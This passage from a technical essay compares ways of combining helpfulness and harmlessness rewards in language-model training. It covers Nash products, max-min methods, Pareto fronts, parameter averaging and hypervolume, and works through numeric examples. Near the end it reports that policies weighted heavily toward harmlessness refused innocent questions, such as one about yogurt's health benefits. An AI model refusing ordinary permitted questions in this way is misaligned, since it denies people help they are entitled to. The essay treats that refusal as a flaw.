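Multiplying gains counts a duplicated reward twice. If a developer trains two identical helpfulness models and multiplies all three gains, the product squares the helpfulness gain. The products become 16 for A, 10.6 for B and 3 for C, so A wins. A separate reward for each of Safe RLHF's 14 harm categories could give harmlessness an exponent up to 14 times that of helpfulness.

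Exponents can correct for exact copies. Two identical helpfulness models with exponents of 1/2 each have the same effect as one with an exponent of 1, and splitting the credence in a theory between two identical versions also leaves the product unchanged. But real rewards overlap only partly, and Nash's axioms don't determine how to divide an exponent between them.

Scale invariance discards real differences in stakes along with arbitrary ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes an act that would benefit a human very slightly but cause massive harm to animals that have a 49% probability of having moral standing. It seems reckless to go ahead just because there is a 51% probability that they don't. But if this is the only choice, there is nothing to trade between the theories, and one version of the Moral Marketplace Theory would follow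 the theory with more credence.

Kaczmarek and colleagues consider indifference to scale an advantage because it prevents fanaticism. If someone has almost no faith in a religion, it can't take over their charitable giving merely because it values a saved soul at an astronomical number of lives. Stakes within a theory still matter, as they did for Jenny, as long as the theories bargain over several choices together.

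The bread recipes show the same drawback for rewards. Suppose the reference reply is an ordinary recipe that scores 2.99 on harmlessness and 0 on helpfulness. The helpfulness gains are then the same as for the chemicals, and the harmlessness gains are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, one hundredth of those for the chemicals. Multiplying the gains therefore ranks the recipes in the same order as the chemical replies, and the most helpful recipe loses because of a meaningless difference in safety.

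Moving the harmlessness zero to a severe violation fixes this for the recipes. If such a violation scores −10, the harmlessness gains are 13.00, 13.01 and 13.02, and the most helpful recipe wins easily. But with the same zero, the products for the chemicals are 44, 27.6 and 13, so the most dangerous reply, A, also wins.

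## Raise the lowest reward first

Sums and products let a large enough gain on one reward make up for a loss on another. Max-min prevents this by picking the option whose lowest reward is highest. In the household chemicals example, it picks B, whose lowest score is 2, as leximin did.

Leximin differs from max-min only in breaking ties by the next-lowest reward, so it ranks A above C, although both have a lowest score of 1. The tie-break matters most when no policy can raise one group's reward above 0. If every other group's reward is above 0, max-min treats all policies that give that group 0 as equally good, while leximin ranks them by the next-lowest reward.

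### The case for the worst off

The moral argument is that a higher total doesn't compensate the people who lose, because the gains go to someone else. The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit those who have least. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply a similar egalitarian principle to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They worry that a policy trained on one reward model can neglect a minority without anyone deciding that it should.

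Pooling the comparisons causes this neglect. If ten annotators prefer the longer of two answers 90% of the time and an eleventh prefers it 10% of the time, the pooled figure is 83%, so the eleventh annotator's opposite preference looks like a little extra noise.

Developers can also apply max-min to qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of to people. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) describes the aim as a model with "no obvious drawback for any of the objectives". The argument from fairness doesn't carry over, because a quality can't be treated unfairly the way a person can. To justify max-min here, the developer has to believe that a serious failure on any one quality ruins a reply, which is more plausible for safety than for tone.

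The main objection to max-min is that it can greatly reduce most users' rewards to raise the lowest ones slightly. Suppose one policy gives 90 users a reward of 5 and 10 users a reward of 1, and another gives all 100 users 1.1. Max-min ranks the second policy higher, although 90 users lose 3.9 each so that 10 can gain 0.1 each.

Max-min has one practical advantage over sums and products, since adding an exact copy of a reward doesn't change its objective. Two identical helpfulness models have the same minimum as one.

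### How MaxMin-RLHF trains a policy

Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the annotators fall into a few groups, but that nobody knows who belongs to which. Their method has five steps:

1. Start with one reward model for each group.
2. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its members' choices, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
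4. Estimate the current policy's average reward for each group, and find the group with the lowest.
5. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty, and return to step 4.

The policy therefore maximises

lowest of the groups' average rewards − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The rule compares average rewards, so it can favour different replies than max-min applied to each reply separately. A policy that writes A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time averages 2.2 on both rewards, which is higher than B's lowest reward of 2. If the KL penalty is negligible, the trained policy never writes B. Maximising the product of averages had the same effect for the same reason.

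In a first experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a group in which 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward model made the reviews positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them both positive and short.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. It tested three pairs of groups with different preferences, with 30 training users in each group. The clustering step put every user in the right group by its fourth round. A single reward model predicted 70.4% of the second group's choices when the groups were the same size, but only 42.0% when the first group had ten times as many users.

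The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, for the first and second group in each pair.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| One reward model, groups at 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

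MaxMin-RLHF beat the model trained on the 10-to-1 mixture by 10 to 15 points for the second group. However, its reward models learned from equal numbers of users, so the model trained on the equal mixture is the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF beat that model by 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points for the second group. Balancing the data alone had raised that group's win rate by 7 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The results are a good reason to keep a majority from dominating the data, but they are weak evidence for max-min itself.

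### Small groups and noisy groups

Training a separate reward model for each group has a drawback when a group is small, because that group's model learns from few comparisons. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film review experiment with smaller minorities in *SharedRep-RLHF*. They found that under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority did roughly as well as the majority only once its share reached about 20%.

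They address this by learning what the groups have in common from everyone's comparisons. All the reward models share one layer that scores a reply on a few traits, and only the weights on those traits differ between groups. This improved win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF on tasks that included mathematics and dialogue. But the other groups' data can't help much if a minority cares about something that nobody else does.

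Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train the policy directly on comparisons, without reward models. (Their method, abbreviated GRPO, is unrelated to group-relative training.) The loss measures how badly the policy predicts each group's choices. After each step, they multiply the sampled group's weight by an exponential of that group's loss, so the groups that the policy predicts worst come to dominate training.

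Ramesh and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, the method improved loss and accuracy for the worst-predicted group and narrowed the gap between groups. But the prompt named the group, so the model could learn a different answer for each country and didn't have to trade one country's preferences against another's. The experiment therefore tested only whether the model learned all five equally well. Ramesh and colleagues concede that optimising for the worst case can lower average performance, and they offer a setting between optimising for the worst case and optimising for the average.

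The prediction loss uses only differences in reward between replies, so a group's arbitrary zero can't affect it. But a high loss can mean either that the policy neglects a group or that the group's members disagree with each other. The average loss can fall to 0.10 for a group whose members choose the same reply 98% of the time, but no policy can get it below 0.69 for a group whose members choose at random. That group may keep gaining weight even though there is nothing more to learn from it.

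*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related risk, that users' preferences will differ from those in the training data. Its method guards against the worst such shift instead of protecting named groups.

### Who counts as worst off

Max-min compares the levels of different rewards, but Bradley–Terry data do not support that comparison. Adding 3 to every harmlessness score changes no predicted preference, but it makes the lowest scores 4 for A, 2.3 for B and 1 for C, so max-min picks A. Multiplying the original harmlessness scores by 4, the change that made leximin pick A, gives the same lowest scores.

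After either change, helpfulness is the lower score for every reply, so harmlessness has no influence. *MPO* (Wang, Gui et al., 2025) warns that a reward that is lower than the others on every reply will dominate training in this way. An ordinary offset can cause this, since even a single reward model's averages in the *Rufus-Air* recipe differed by more than 20 points between datasets.

Step 4 of MaxMin-RLHF compares the average scores of separately trained reward models. Unless the developer aligns the models' zeros, a group may appear worst off only because its reward model has the lowest offset. Leximin has the same problem, because it compares the lowest scores first. Its tie-break rarely applies, since two learned scores are almost never equal.

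More careful annotators produce larger gaps between scores. In a weighted sum this gives them more influence, but under max-min it gives them less when scores are positive, because higher scores make their group look better off. Suppose the harmlessness annotators were four times as noisy, which would divide their scores by 4. The lowest scores would then be 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and C, the reply these annotators like best, would win. When scores are negative, larger gaps make a group look worse off and so give it more influence.

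Mukherjee and colleagues prove a related result, that in their model the group with the lowest reward has the ideal policy with the highest entropy, which spreads probability most evenly over replies. Noisy choices tend to produce such a policy because they flatten the fitted reward. But adding a constant to a group's rewards leaves its ideal policy unchanged, so the result can hold only when something else has fixed the zero point of each group's rewards.

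A group could exploit this by deliberately making its choices less consistent. According to Zhong and colleagues, later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues shows that training methods of this kind are not always strategyproof, meaning that annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

### Giving each reward a baseline

A developer can fix the comparison by measuring each reward from a baseline. The table shows which reply wins under max-min with each measure. For regret, the winner is the reply whose largest regret is smallest.

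| Measure | Original scores | Harmlessness + 3 | Harmlessness × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | B | A | A |
| Gain over the reference reply | B | B | A |
| Chance of beating the reference reply | B | B | A |
| Regret against the best reply | B | B | C |
| Share of the best possible gain | B | B | B |

Measuring rewards as gains over the reference model treats that model as equally good for everyone. If it already serves one group well and another badly, both groups still start at zero. Raising the lowest gain then favors equal improvement, which may leave the original inequality in place.

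The chance of beating the reference reply is easier to interpret than a gain, since readers know what 88% means. But both give the same ranking, because the chance is always the same increasing function, σ, of the gain. Using it to compare groups assumes that two groups are equally well off when they prefer the new reply equally often, however much they care.

A group's regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have had. On helpfulness, the regrets are 0 for A, 1.7 for B and 3 for C, and on harmlessness they are 2, 1 and 0. B has the smallest maximum regret, at 1.7, compared with 2 for A and 3 for C. Multiplying the harmlessness scores by 4 also multiplies their regrets by 4, so it now favours C, whereas with gains it favoured A.

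Regret works better than gain when the options differ little on one reward. Among the bread recipes, maximizing the lowest gain picks C, the least helpful, because all the harmlessness gains are tiny. Minimizing the largest regret picks A, because no recipe loses more than 0.02 points of harmlessness.

Wang, Gui and colleagues use a version of regret for whole policies. From each reward they subtract

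β log(average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's replies)

This is the highest value of average reward minus KL penalty that any policy could reach on that reward alone. What remains is the group's regret with a minus sign, and a little algebra shows that

regret = β · KL(policy ‖ the group's own ideal policy)

Their objective is therefore to minimize the policy's greatest distance from any group's ideal policy. The solution multiplies the ideal policies together, each raised to a power, and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is equivalent to optimizing a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that come from the max-min problem. For the three chemical replies, with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the solution gives 42% A, 31% B and 27% C. Adding 3 to every harmlessness reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, but multiplying the harmlessness rewards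 by 4 changes them to 16% A, 27% B and 57% C.

They compared methods by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to be helpful, harmless and humorous. With the stronger of two KL penalties, the lowest of the three win rates against the starting model was 53.1% for their method, 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF with standardised rewards, and 50.0% for averaging three specialised models with equal weights. With the weaker penalty, all three methods made the model less helpful than the starting model, with helpfulness win rates of 46.3%, 44.6% and 44.8%. These results don't isolate the effect of the choice of baseline, because MaxMin-RLHF used public reward models while the other two methods combined policies trained directly on the comparisons.

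*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, 2026) also uses regret. The method finds hidden types of annotator, trains a policy for each, and combines these into one policy by limiting the worst regret. It needs annotators to compare three or more replies at a time so that the types can be identified.

### Shares of the best possible gain

Dividing each gain by the largest gain available on that reward removes the unit as well as the zero. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed this solution to Nash's bargaining problem in 1975. The largest gains over the reference are 4 on helpfulness and 3 on harmlessness, which gives these shares:

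| Reply | Helpfulness share | Harmlessness share | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| B | 0.575 | 0.667 | 0.575 |
| C | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

B wins. Multiplying either reward by a positive number doesn't change the result, because it multiplies the gain and the largest gain by the same factor. If the policy can mix replies and the rule compares averages, the best mixture is 53% A and 47% C, with a share of 0.65 on each reward.

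Kalai and Smorodinsky dropped Nash's condition that removing unchosen deals must not change the outcome. They required instead that a person must not end up worse off when new options let that person gain more at every level of the other's gain. The drawback is that an extreme reply can change the result without being chosen. If the policy could also write a refusal that scores 0 on helpfulness and 10 on harmlessness, the lowest shares would become 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.25 for C, so C would win.

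The best possible gain is also hard to measure in training. Measuring it requires training a separate policy for each reward, and a policy that exploits errors in its reward model will make the maximum look too high. Any policy's gain on that reward then looks like too small a share of the maximum, so raising the lowest share first can give the most priority to the least reliable reward model. *ParetoHqD* (2025) uses a similar scale to describe a compromise between rewards, giving each reward's value as a fraction of the distance from its minimum to its maximum.

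This rule ignores differences in stakes, as standardising and multiplying gains do. B therefore wins among the bread recipes too when the reference is an ordinary recipe.

### Between the sum and the minimum

A developer who finds max-min too strict can choose a rule between it and the sum. Xiong and Singh use the family of power means:

R = (w₁r₁^p + … + wₙrₙ^p)^(1/p), with p at most 1 and weights that add up to 1

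At p = 1 this is the weighted sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes a product, with the weights as exponents, and as p falls towards −∞ it becomes the minimum. With equal weights, the three replies score as follows:

| p | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 2.5 | 2.15 | 2 |
| 0 (product) | 2 | 2.14 | 1.73 |
| −1 | 1.6 | 2.14 | 1.5 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

B ranks above A once p falls below about 0.3. The rules between the sum, the product and the minimum need both a common zero and a common unit, whereas those three rules don't need both.

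*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) describes another compromise, an average that gives exponentially larger weights to lower scores. A temperature sets how close this average is to the minimum. The temperature is in units of reward, so rescaling the rewards changes how strongly the rule favors the lowest score.

Xiong and Singh optimise a power mean without retraining from scratch by setting a target for it and repeatedly moving the policy towards the set of rewards that meets the target. The direction of each move gives the weights for an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards, which existing methods can optimise.

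Power means generally require non-negative scores, so Xiong and Singh assume that every reward lies between 0 and the same upper limit B. They note that comparisons don't determine the constant added to each reward, so they also assume that some known policy averages the same value C on every reward. Together, these assumptions give the rewards a common level. C doesn't affect which reward is lowest, but it can change which reply wins under other power means. If the mediocre reference reply scores 4 on both rewards instead of 0, then at p = −1 reply A beats reply B by 6.154 to 6.146.

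Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range, so a developer who wants to use the formula has to choose one, and that choice can determine which reply wins. If the developer maps helpfulness scores from 0 to 4, and harmlessness scores from 0 to 3, onto the interval from 0 to 1, B has the highest minimum, at 0.575. If the harmlessness range instead starts at −10, the score of a severe violation, the minima become 0.85 for A, 0.575 for B and 0.25 for C. Max-min then picks A, the most dangerous reply, because the wider range gives all three replies high harmlessness scores.

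## Compute the trade-off curve and leave the choice to people

The rules so far all set how much of one reward to give up for another before anyone has seen the trained model. A developer could instead train policies for the whole range of trade-offs, show people how each one behaves, and let them choose. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) argues that engineers who fix the weights in advance have to guess what users will want, and that the model then reflects the engineers' priorities. Its supplement adds that people's preferences change, and that a developer who already has policies for the whole range can respond without retraining.

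Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give an example of what people would compare. They trained a model that takes the reward weights as part of its prompt, and asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and recommended checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Most people could say which answer they prefer without knowing what a point of harmlessness is worth.

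### A curve without units

One policy dominates another if its average is at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or shifting it, even by a different amount for each prompt, doesn't change which of two policies has the higher average, so the front contains the same policies.

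The front therefore passes Sen's test even when each reward has its own arbitrary zero and unit. The dictatorship result does not apply because the front does not rank the policies on it.

If the KL penalty's coefficient β stays fixed, doubling the harmlessness scores also weakens the penalty relative to harmlessness, so training moves the more cautious policies further from the reference policy. Treating closeness to the reference policy as another objective removes this dependence.

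### The reply that no weights select

In the household chemicals example, no single reply dominates B. A is more helpful but less harmless, and C is the reverse. Yet no weighted sum picks B. Let one point of harmlessness be worth v points of helpfulness:

- B beats A if 2.3 + 2v > 4 + v, so v must be above 1.7.
- B beats C if 2.3 + 2v > 1 + 3v, so v must be below 1.3.

Trying more weights would not find B, because B lies just inside the line from A to C. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as a well-known limit of linear methods, which miss any solution inside the convex hull, the outline formed by joining the outermost points with straight lines.

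Randomising changes which options are on the front. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 2.5 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, so it is more helpful than B and equally harmless. If it writes A slightly less often, such as 45% of the time, it beats B on both. B is therefore on the front for single replies but not for policies that can randomise. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that when policies can randomise, the averages they can reach form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a policy that is best for some user can always be a mixture of non-random policies, with no more policies in the mixture than there are objectives (two here).

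Even then, the weights don't identify a particular mixture. At v = 1.5, A and C tie, so every mixture of them scores the same. At any other value, one of the two scores higher than any mixture of them.

Whether the lottery is better than B is also debatable. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) raises the same objection as Fan and colleagues, that a policy can have good averages on both objectives and still do badly every time. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) cites the survey's advice to combine the averages when a policy runs many times and its returns accumulate. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) points out that medical treatment is different because each patient cares about their own outcome. Someone who receives the most dangerous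 reply about household chemicals is in the same position as the patient, because a safe reply to someone else doesn't protect them.

The lottery's advantage also depends on how the scores are spaced. If we take the logarithm of every score, the even lottery averages 0.69 on helpfulness and 0.55 on harmlessness, while B gets 0.83 and 0.69 and so dominates it. Shifting or rescaling the scores doesn't change which randomised policies are on the front, but a nonlinear transformation can. For Bradley–Terry scores, only the assumption about annotator noise justifies choosing one spacing over another.

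A developer who wants B to be available can trace the front with a different rule. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best value on each objective. For single replies with equal weights, this is the same as minimising the largest regret, and it gives B. Other weights give A or C.

### From many training runs to one

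The direct way to trace the trade-off curve is to train a separate policy for each set of weights. Most later work tries to avoid training so many policies.

Multi-objective DPO (2024) removes the reinforcement learning. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the method fits reward models to all but one of the objectives, then trains the policy directly on the comparisons for the remaining one, using the reward models as a correction. It still needs a separate policy for each set of weights.

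Rewarded soups needs only one policy per reward. Starting from the same model, the developer trains one policy for each reward and then averages their parameters:

θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a network that doesn't work. Rame and colleagues found that it works here, and suggest this is because both policies stay close to their common starting point, where averaging parameters is nearly the same as averaging predictions. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model writing summaries, averaging the policies from two training runs gave a trade-off curve about as good as the one from many runs. Measured by the area between the curve and an ideal point, where less is better, averaging scored 0.367 against 0.340 for many runs on news articles, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts. They had no general proof that the method works.

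Multi-objective decoding (2024) combines the specialised policies while they write, multiplying them as Wang, Gui and colleagues do but with weights the user chooses. Xiong and Singh give the formula, for weights that add up to 1:

combined policy(y | x) ∝ policy₁(y | x)^w₁ · policy₂(y | x)^w₂

With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, a policy trained only on helpfulness writes A 81% of the time, and one trained only on harmlessness writes it 9% of the time. Combining them with equal weights gives a policy that writes A 43% of the time, exactly as training on the equally weighted sum would. In practice, the method combines predictions one token at a time, which only approximates the formula. It also must run every specialised model at each step.

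A single policy can also learn to handle any set of weights. Rewards-in-Context (2024) puts target scores in the prompt and trains on examples labelled with their scores, so it requires the range of each reward. Panacea (2024) feeds the weights into small trainable matrices inside the network.

Two later methods improve on these results. Bone Soups (2025) averages parameters as rewarded soups does, but trains each specialist on an uneven mixture of the rewards instead of a single reward. Lee and colleagues' MAESTRO puts an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question and trains one policy on the sum of the rewards with those weights.

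Sampling mostly near-equal weights during training worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but made the trade-off curve collapse for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore keeps adjusting the sampling towards the weights on which the current policy performs worst.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the two rewards. Hypervolume measures the quality of the whole front, and higher is better. The last column gives the lowest weighted score across 11 weight settings.

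| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Score at the worst-served weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

Training 11 separate policies took 102 GPU hours, and MAESTRO matched or beat them in the plotted fronts. The differences in hypervolume are much larger than the variation across five runs. But every method used Llama 2 7B, a small, old model. Lee and colleagues also had to reimplement Panacea, and they left out the last step of Bone Soups because its published code tuned that step on data that overlapped the training set.

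On summarisation, MAESTRO scored only negligibly higher than Bone Soups (1.478 against 1.470). The two rewards there, for a good summary and for faithfulness to the original, barely conflict, so there is little trade-off for people to choose. They rank a pair of replies the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails.

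### What a slider setting means

An interface might let people choose a policy with a slider that sets the weight on helpfulness to w and the weight on harmlessness to 1 − w. The table shows how often the ideal policy writes A, the most helpful and least safe reply, when β = 0.1 and the starting probabilities are equal.

| Weight on helpfulness | Original scores | Harmlessness scores doubled |
|---|---|---|
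| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 41% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 99.8% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 99.7% |

On the original scale, almost all the change happens between slider values of 0.3 and 0.5. Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 result by Indraneel Das and John Dennis that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced points on a front.

The doubling changes the policy at a slider setting of 0.5 from one that almost always writes A to one that almost always writes C. MAESTRO's "50% harmless" has the same problem because its policy trains on the raw weighted sum. The meaning of the percentage depends on the scales of two reward models, which users know nothing about.

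Rewarded soups has a slider over λ, which is less sensitive to units. Without a KL penalty, doubling a reward doesn't change which parameters maximise it, so the two specialists and the model halfway between them stay the same. But halfway between two sets of parameters need not be what someone who cares equally about both rewards wants. The supplement works out the best mixture when each reward falls off with the square of the distance from its best parameters:

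λᵢ is proportional to μᵢηᵢ

Here μᵢ is the user's weight on reward i, and ηᵢ measures how steeply that reward falls off. Doubling the harmlessness scores doubles their η, so if the two rewards were equally steep before, the best share for the harmlessness specialist rises from 1/2 to 2/3 for a user who weights them equally.

Some tests of whether a model follows the slider have the same problem. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) measures compliance by the cosine similarity between the weights and the rewards obtained, which is highest when the rewards are in the same proportion as the weights. For a user who asks for equal weights, C scores 0.89 and A scores 0.86. Doubling the harmlessness scores reverses the order, with A at 0.95 and C at 0.81.

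The simplest remedy is to label the settings by behaviour, for instance by how many dangerous requests and how many innocent ones the model refuses. A developer should record people's choice in the same terms, because refusal rates will still describe what people chose after someone retrains the harmlessness model, when a saved weight of 0.4 may produce a very different policy.

### Measuring a whole front

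Researchers usually compare two methods by the hypervolume of each method's front. With two rewards, this is the area that the front dominates, bounded by a chosen reference point. For a single reply, the hypervolume is the product of the reply's gains over that point, as in Nash bargaining.

*The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) lists the main advantages of comparing fronts by hypervolume. A front that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume. Rescaling a reward, and the reference point with it, multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor, so the order of the fronts stays the same.

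When neither front dominates, which method covers the larger area can depend on the reference point. Suppose one method finds A and B, and another finds A and C. Measured from the reference reply at (0, 0), the first covers an area of 4 + 2.3 = 6.3 and the second covers 4 + 2 = 6. A common convention sets the reference point at or slightly below the worst score that any tested method obtained on each reward. If a third method produces D, the safe but useless reply that scores −4 and 2, the reference point moves to (−4, 0). The areas become 14.3 and 18, so adding a poor third method reverses the ranking of the first two.

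*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that hypervolume can be highly sensitive to the choice of reference point, and that a solution outside the region this point defines adds nothing to the hypervolume. *APEX* (2026), which balances several rewards in image generation, uses different reference points for different analyses. Lee and colleagues set the reference point for each reward below the worst score from any method, by 10% of the range, so the weakest methods in their comparison affect the hypervolumes in the table.

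Nonlinear rescaling can also reverse which front has the larger hypervolume. *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Tu, Gandy and colleagues, 2022) shows that an increasing transformation of each objective can do this while leaving the undominated options unchanged. For example, if we square the harmlessness scores and measure from (0, 0) again, the hypervolume is 10.9 for the front with A and B and 12 for the front with A and C. Hypervolume therefore settles the comparison only when one front dominates the other. When neither does, it helps to see the fronts themselves.

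The last column of the BeaverTails table, the lowest weighted score, is more fragile because it compares the levels of the two rewards, as max-min does. Adding a constant to every harmlessness score could therefore change which method looks best. MAESTRO reduces this problem in training by choosing training weights from something close to each reply's rank within a batch, but the reported measure uses raw scores.

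### Who chooses, and from what

A chatbot needs a default setting, because most users will never adjust a slider. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) treats having to ask users for weights as a drawback and proposes a method that works without them. Someone has to choose the default for everyone else, so the trade-off curve doesn't remove the need for an exchange rate. Whoever picks A over every mixture of A and C values a point of harmlessness at no more than 1.5 points of helpfulness.

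The best reply is that people can read what each policy writes before they decide, and that a panel of users or an outside body can make the decision instead of the engineers. Developers could also ask people about trade-offs before training, but those people would be judging a policy they had not seen.

Letting each user choose is easier to defend for humour or length than for safety, where the harm can fall on someone else. Lee and colleagues' example instruction pairs a request for help making a bomb with a setting of 80% harmless. A user who wanted that help would ask for 0%. Rame and colleagues accept that personalisation needs bounds, and suggest that carefully inspected specialist models could set them. Each bound is a threshold that the developer has to choose.

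The front also becomes hard to inspect as rewards are added. Varying the weights in steps of 0.1 gives 11 settings for two rewards and 66 for three. A separate reward for each of Safe RLHF's 14 harm categories would give more than a million. People could instead start from one policy and ask for a little more of one quality at a time. But they would then see only policies close to the starting one, so whoever chose it would have a large influence on the outcome.

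A front can be misleading if its reward models are flawed. When Lee and colleagues trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded those refusals, while a separate one penalised them. When the policies were scored with separate reward models, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front got worse on both rewards. MAESTRO still had the best front, but the front from Rewards-in-Context collapsed.

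People who read the replies would notice the refusal about yogurt, which doesn't show up in the training scores, and could avoid that part of the front. This is a good reason to choose a policy by its behaviour. But people could choose a policy that is cautious about chemicals and still answers questions about yogurt only if some setting of the weights had produced one.

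## Ask people about trade-offs, or use rankings alone

People can judge policies well, but only after someone has trained them. To learn the exchange rate from data before training, a developer could ask annotators to compare replies that differ on several qualities at once. Alternatively, the developer could do without an exchange rate and use only which reply wins each comparison, ignoring the margin.

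### Fitting weights to overall choices

Suppose annotators say which of two replies is better overall, and the developer already has a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model. The developer can then fit the weights to the choices:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(w₁Δr₁ + w₂Δr₂)

Here Δr₁ and Δr₂ are the gaps between the two replies on each reward. In the household chemicals example, suppose annotators prefer A to C 62% of the time and C to the reference reply 88% of the time. These percentages correspond to log odds of 0.5 and 2, so

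3w₁ − 2w₂ = 0.5 and w₁ + 3w₂ = 2

Both weights are 0.5. If the harmlessness scores double, the equations become 3w₁ − 4w₂ = 0.5 and w₁ + 6w₂ = 2, and the harmlessness weight falls to 0.25. Every reply keeps the same total, so the arbitrary unit has no effect. The total is still measured in units of annotator noise, but because there is only one total, β can compensate for its scale.

The developer learns less when choices have no noise. For such choices, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) solves a linear program to find weights that agree with every choice. If annotators always prefer A to C, the developer learns only that a point of harmlessness is worth less than 1.5 points of helpfulness, and further comparisons narrow the range.

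Even when weights are learned from people's choices, the rewards' arbitrary scales can easily affect the result by accident. *REMOR* (2025), which trains a model to write peer reviews, learned weights for several aspects of a review from people's choices of which review was better overall. One version penalises large weights to avoid overfitting, which puts rewards with smaller scores at a disadvantage because they need larger weights to have the same influence. *REMOR* then applied min-max scaling to the fitted weights, which in its usual form turns weights of 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 0.5 and 1. This removes the aspect with the lowest weight, even though people's choices gave it some influence.

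*REMOR* also found that an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gave some aspects negative weights. It considered these unreasonable, so it required the weights to be positive. Negative weights can appear when two qualities nearly always rise together, because the choices then provide little evidence about their separate effects. For example, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.94 in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated replies.

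A negative weight can also be a sign that a weighted sum is the wrong model. Suppose every annotator prefers B to A and B to C. No positive weights rank B first, so the best fit with non-negative weights sets both to zero and gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred in every comparison. If the weights can be negative, the fit penalises both helpfulness and harmlessness, because B ranks first only when both weights are negative.

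In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) discuss the general problem that a linear reward fitted by Bradley–Terry can rank a reply below one that every annotator likes less. They let each reply's score depart slightly from the linear formula, but this departure can't be computed for a new reply, so only the linear part is usable. On one real dataset, choosing the linear part to respect more unanimous and majority preferences led to 16% fewer violations than the Bradley–Terry fit.

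Fitted weights also depend on what annotators notice. If people comparing whole replies miss subtle dangers, harmlessness gets too low a weight, even if safety specialists supplied accurate data for the harmlessness model.

### Attribute ratings and their ranges

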